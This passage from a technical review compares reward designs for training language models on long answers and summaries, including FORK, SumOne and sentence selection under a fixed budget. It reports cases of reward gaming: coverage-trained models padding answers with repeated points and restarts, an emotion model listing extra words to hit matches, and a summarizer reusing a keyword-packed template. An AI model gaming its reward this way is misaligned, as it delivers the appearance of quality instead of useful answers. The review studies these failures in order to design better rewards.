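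*From Refuse to Richness* compares padding directly with omission. Wang and colleagues trained each of two models twice, once with a reward only for having no unsupported sentences and once with a reward only for covering a checklist of key points. The table shows averages over four sets of questions.

| Model and reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Coverage score | Claims per answer |
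|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, untrained | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 |
| Support only | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 |
| Checklist only | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 |

An answer with 36 claims has many more chances to fail than one with 16, so the drop in flawless answers under the checklist reward doesn't mean that individual claims became less accurate. The share of supported claims changed much less during Qwen's training. The checklist reward also raised Qwen's win rate in creative writing from 20.8% to 37.6%, while the support reward cut it to 10.8%.

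The same incentive appears in tasks with very short outputs. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trained a model to name the emotions in a video and rewarded it for words that matched a reference list. The model learned to list many emotion words, since each extra word was another chance of a match, so the researchers added a length penalty.

Ryu and colleagues' medical answers show padding in longer text. Asked whether allergies cause coughing, the model trained only for coverage gave a reasonable answer, offered further help and signed off with "Stay well!" It then started again under new headings and named the same three antihistamines four times. Asked to calculate the work done by a force field, the model trained for coverage on science questions got the right result, then added a verification step in which it wrongly called the field conservative, which would make the work zero.

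### Requiring each sentence to be necessary and correct

The remedy, which Ryu and colleagues call FORK, adds precision to the reward. It works as follows:

1. A language model splits the answer into units of about one sentence and discards greetings, headings and transitions.
2. A grader decides which rubric points the answer satisfies. This gives coverage, as before.
3. For each satisfied point, the grader identifies the units that contribute to it. If there are $K$ of them, each gets $1/K$ of a credit. A unit that contributes to several points adds up its credits.
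4. The grader sets a minimum credit for that answer, lower for questions that call for a long list. Units below it count as unnecessary, and so do units that repeat an earlier one.
5. The grader separately checks whether each unit is factually correct.
6. Precision is the share of units that are both necessary and correct. The reward combines it with coverage:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2) \times \text{precision} \times \text{coverage}}{\beta^2 \times \text{precision} + \text{coverage}}$$

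With $\beta = 1$ this is the ordinary F1, and a higher value gives coverage more weight.

Dividing the credit removes the incentive to repeat a point. A sentence gets full credit if it is the only one to make the point, but only a quarter if four sentences make it.

The choice of average also matters. Suppose a rubric has four equally weighted points, and a model can write three answers in which every sentence is true:

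| Answer | Coverage | Precision | Simple average | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence, making one point | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Four sentences, three of them each making one point | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Twenty sentences, four of them each making one point | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The simple average still gives 0.63 to an answer that omits three of the four points. In training, it produced higher precision than F1 (55.3% against 53.2%) but lower coverage (26.2% against 32.5%), so some of the incentive to omit had returned.

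The next table gives the main results on medical questions. GPT-5.4 did the scoring, and a different model did the grading in training.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Coverage, with more weight on items that forbid something | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
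| Coverage, with two general items for necessity and correctness | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Grader's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK, $\beta = 1$ | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The lengths appear to be in characters. If so, the coverage-only answers nearly filled the 2,000 tokens allowed in training, and they might have grown longer without that limit.

These answers did contain more useful material. Assuming sentences are about equally long, necessary and correct text roughly doubled, from 1,100 characters to 2,300, while the rest grew from 1,300 to 6,900. With FORK, answers have about 1,900 characters of necessary and correct text and 1,700 of other text.

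(The paper's abstract gives the improvement in win rate as 10.6% to 68.0%. The 10.6% belongs to OnlineRubrics, a method that adds new rubric items during training.)

Changing the rubric hardly helped. Giving more weight to items that forbid something, as Mahmoud and colleagues had suggested, left the answers almost as long. The two general items probably failed because each applies to the whole answer. One requires every part of the answer to be needed, so an answer with one superfluous sentence fails it just like an answer with fifty, and the model gains nothing by removing only some of them.

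FORK scored 5.0 points higher than the preference reward on coverage and 5.7 points higher on precision. The win rates were closer, and the preference reward did slightly better on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions, with another judge prompt. Raising $\beta$ to 1.25 brought FORK's coverage to 35.8%, matching the coverage-only reward with answers less than half as long.

Padding was a smaller problem on science questions, where the coverage-only model won 38.6% of comparisons and FORK won 61.5%. But on ResearchQA, a science test that neither model had trained on, the coverage-only model covered 64.4% of the rubric and FORK covered 58.9%.

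GPT-5.4 rated the FORK-trained model's medical answers as more complete than the untrained model's (5.73 against 4.83 out of 7) but less concise (4.49 against 5.58). It rated the two about the same for factual correctness (4.81 against 4.90).

The definition of necessity also depends on the rubric. A useful fact that the rubric's writer didn't think of counts as padding, and a model trained this way would learn to drop it. In one check, Ryu and colleagues removed the units their method rated least necessary from 40 answers. Coverage hardly fell until 40% of the units were gone. This shows that the method finds sentences that add little to coverage of the rubric, though a patient may need some of them.

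Hedging shouldn't help much under FORK. The grader is told that a word such as "may" still asserts a real effect, so it "does not lower the bar" for correctness. Ryu and colleagues didn't test this rule separately.

### Rewarding summaries that let another model restore the source

Another kind of coverage reward hides part of the source and tests how much of the hidden text a model can recover from the summary, so it needs no list of facts. In *The Summary Loop*, Laban, Hsi and colleagues (2021) blanked out 15 keywords in a news article and had a second model fill them in with the summary's help. From the share it filled in correctly, they subtracted the share it could guess without a summary, which was about a third.

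Longer summaries scored higher, so Laban and colleagues set a length limit. Even with the limit, the summarizer sometimes used the form "X talks with Y about the Z" for every article, because this fitted several keywords into a few words whatever the story was. The researchers added penalties for such templates and for repeated phrases.

*SumOne*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), applies the idea to AI agents, whose records of past actions and search results keep growing as they work. A two-billion-parameter model summarizes the older part of the record so that the agent doesn't have to reread it. Training works in four steps:

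1. The summarizer writes several summaries of the older record.
2. The program divides that record into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides half of them at random.
3. A larger model, which doesn't change during training, tries to rewrite the hidden blocks from the summary and the text that is still visible.
4. A judge compares each rewritten block with the original. Precision $p_i$ is the share of the rewritten content that the original supports, and recall $r_i$ is the share of the original that the rewriting recovers.

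The reward for a summary $S$ is

$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i \in \Omega}(p_i + r_i) - \lambda\,\frac{|S|}{L_{\max}},$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of hidden blocks, $|S|$ is the summary's length and $L_{\max}$ is the maximum length.

A vague summary should do badly on this test. Suppose a hidden block records that a login test timed out after the agent edited a settings file. The summary "The agent ran some tests and found a problem" is true and would pass an entailment check, but the second model can't tell from that summary which test failed or why. If the model guesses, precision falls, and if it writes something equally general, recall is low.

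The reward still leaves some room for vagueness because it adds precision and recall instead of taking their harmonic mean. A cautious reconstruction with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 scores 1.0, the same as one with 0.5 for both. Zhang and colleagues didn't test vague summaries directly. The reward also doesn't check the summary's accuracy, so a false statement lowers the score only if it leads the second model to reconstruct a hidden block incorrectly.

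*MaxIM* (2026) scores summaries more strictly. A model answers multiple-choice questions about a research paper using only the summary, and gets 1 point for a right answer, −1/3 for a wrong one and 0 for saying the summary doesn't contain enough information. With four options, random guessing earns 0 on average, so a summary that answers none of the questions should earn nothing.

*SumOne* penalizes length because a summary that copied most of the record would make reconstruction easy. The best value of $\lambda$ that Zhang and colleagues found was 0.1, at which a summary of the maximum length loses 0.1 out of a possible 2. Lengthening a summary from a quarter to half of the maximum subtracts 0.025, so the extra text increases the total reward if it raises precision and recall by more than 1.25 percentage points each. At $\lambda = 0.5$, it would have to raise both by more than 6.25 points.

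The ablation fits this arithmetic. With $\lambda = 0.01$, summaries were needlessly long without a matching gain in performance. With 0.2 or 0.5, they left out useful information and performance fell on both tests. A penalty meant to stop padding can therefore bring omission back if it is too strong.

Performance on real tasks suggests that the summaries kept specific details. The next table compares *SumOne* with the same small model trained with the same length penalty but on a judge's direct rating of each summary. DeepSearchQA tests web research, SWE-bench Verified tests software repair, and LongMemEval-S tests question answering about past conversations.

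| What the agent or model reads | DeepSearchQA | SWE-bench Verified | LongMemEval-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Summary by the untrained small model | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Summary after training on a judge's rating | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Summary after reconstruction training | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

With the reconstruction-trained summaries, the agent came within 0.04 of its full-record score on both agent tasks, at about a quarter of the cost. Training used no KL penalty, so the reward and its length term were enough to keep the summaries informative. On LongMemEval-S, however, the summaries still left out a lot.

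### Fixing the length in advance

The 2018 length ratio removed the gain from stopping early but rewarded extra words. A fixed length removes both incentives. *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, by Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), does this without any training. A language model writes 12 summaries of the same article, and a program splits them into sentences and picks three to form the final summary. Each sentence has a utility of

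$$u = \lambda_{\text{cov}}\, g + \lambda_{\text{fact}}\, m,$$

where $g$ measures its word overlap with the source and $m$ is its factuality score from MiniCheck. The program also avoids choosing sentences that resemble each other.

The selector always fills its sentence budget if there are enough sentences, so when it leaves out a doubtful sentence, another takes its place. In tests with budgets of two to five sentences, every selected summary had the requested number. BART, an older summarization model, wrote five sentences only 14% of the time when asked for five. The selected summaries usually had more words than BART's own, so brevity doesn't explain their higher faithfulness scores.

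The researchers tested the effect of the weights using eight candidate summaries per article. They compared weights of about a third each for coverage, factuality and avoiding repetition with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 respectively. FactCC is an automatic faithfulness score like AlignScore, and ROUGE-Lsum is a version of ROUGE-L for summaries of several sentences.

| Generator and dataset | FactCC | MiniCheck | AlignScore | ROUGE-Lsum |
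|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, CNN/Daily Mail | 48.8 → 50.0 | 86.2 → 87.8 | 81.3 → 82.0 | 19.5 → 19.0 |
| BART, CNN/Daily Mail | 74.3 → 74.7 | 97.5 → 97.6 | 92.1 → 92.6 | 23.4 → 23.1 |
| Llama, Multi-News | 52.6 → 53.6 | 78.2 → 79.3 | 68.9 → 69.8 | 30.4 → 29.6 |
| PRIMERA, Multi-News | 42.3 → 43.8 | 79.4 → 80.4 | 65.6 → 66.4 | 33.4 → 32.8 |

Emphasizing factuality raised these scores by at most 1.6 points and lowered ROUGE-Lsum by 0.3 to 0.8. MiniCheck's gain is unsurprising because the selector uses it, but the other two scores also rose.

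Selecting sentences at all had a much larger effect than changing the weights. In the main experiment, Llama's MiniCheck score on CNN/Daily Mail rose from 76.0 for summaries written in one go to 87.6 for selected ones, while ROUGE-Lsum fell from 35.3 to 22.9. Human readers still rated the selected summaries higher for capturing the most important information (4.34 against 3.71 out of 5), which suggests that the lower ROUGE-Lsum did not reflect a loss of important content. They preferred the selected summaries in 61 of 100 comparisons and the ordinary ones in 26, though only one student judged each pair.

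A fixed length doesn't prevent vagueness, because a safe, general sentence fills a slot as well as a specific one. Suppose "Officials discussed the bridge" scores 0.3 for coverage and 1.0 for factuality, while "Engineers closed the bridge after finding cracks in two cables" scores 0.7 and 0.8. With balanced weights, the specific sentence has the higher utility, 0.50 against 0.43. With the factuality-heavy weights, the vague sentence has the higher utility, 0.66 against 0.62. Under those weights, a specific sentence scores higher only if its lead in coverage is more than three times its deficit in factuality.

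A length limit also doesn't ensure that the available space goes to the right content. In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026), training a summarizer to preserve what later reasoning needed produced an improvement that capping an untrained summarizer at 128 tokens did not. If a source's important facts fit in two sentences, a selector that must choose three will add one that readers don't need.
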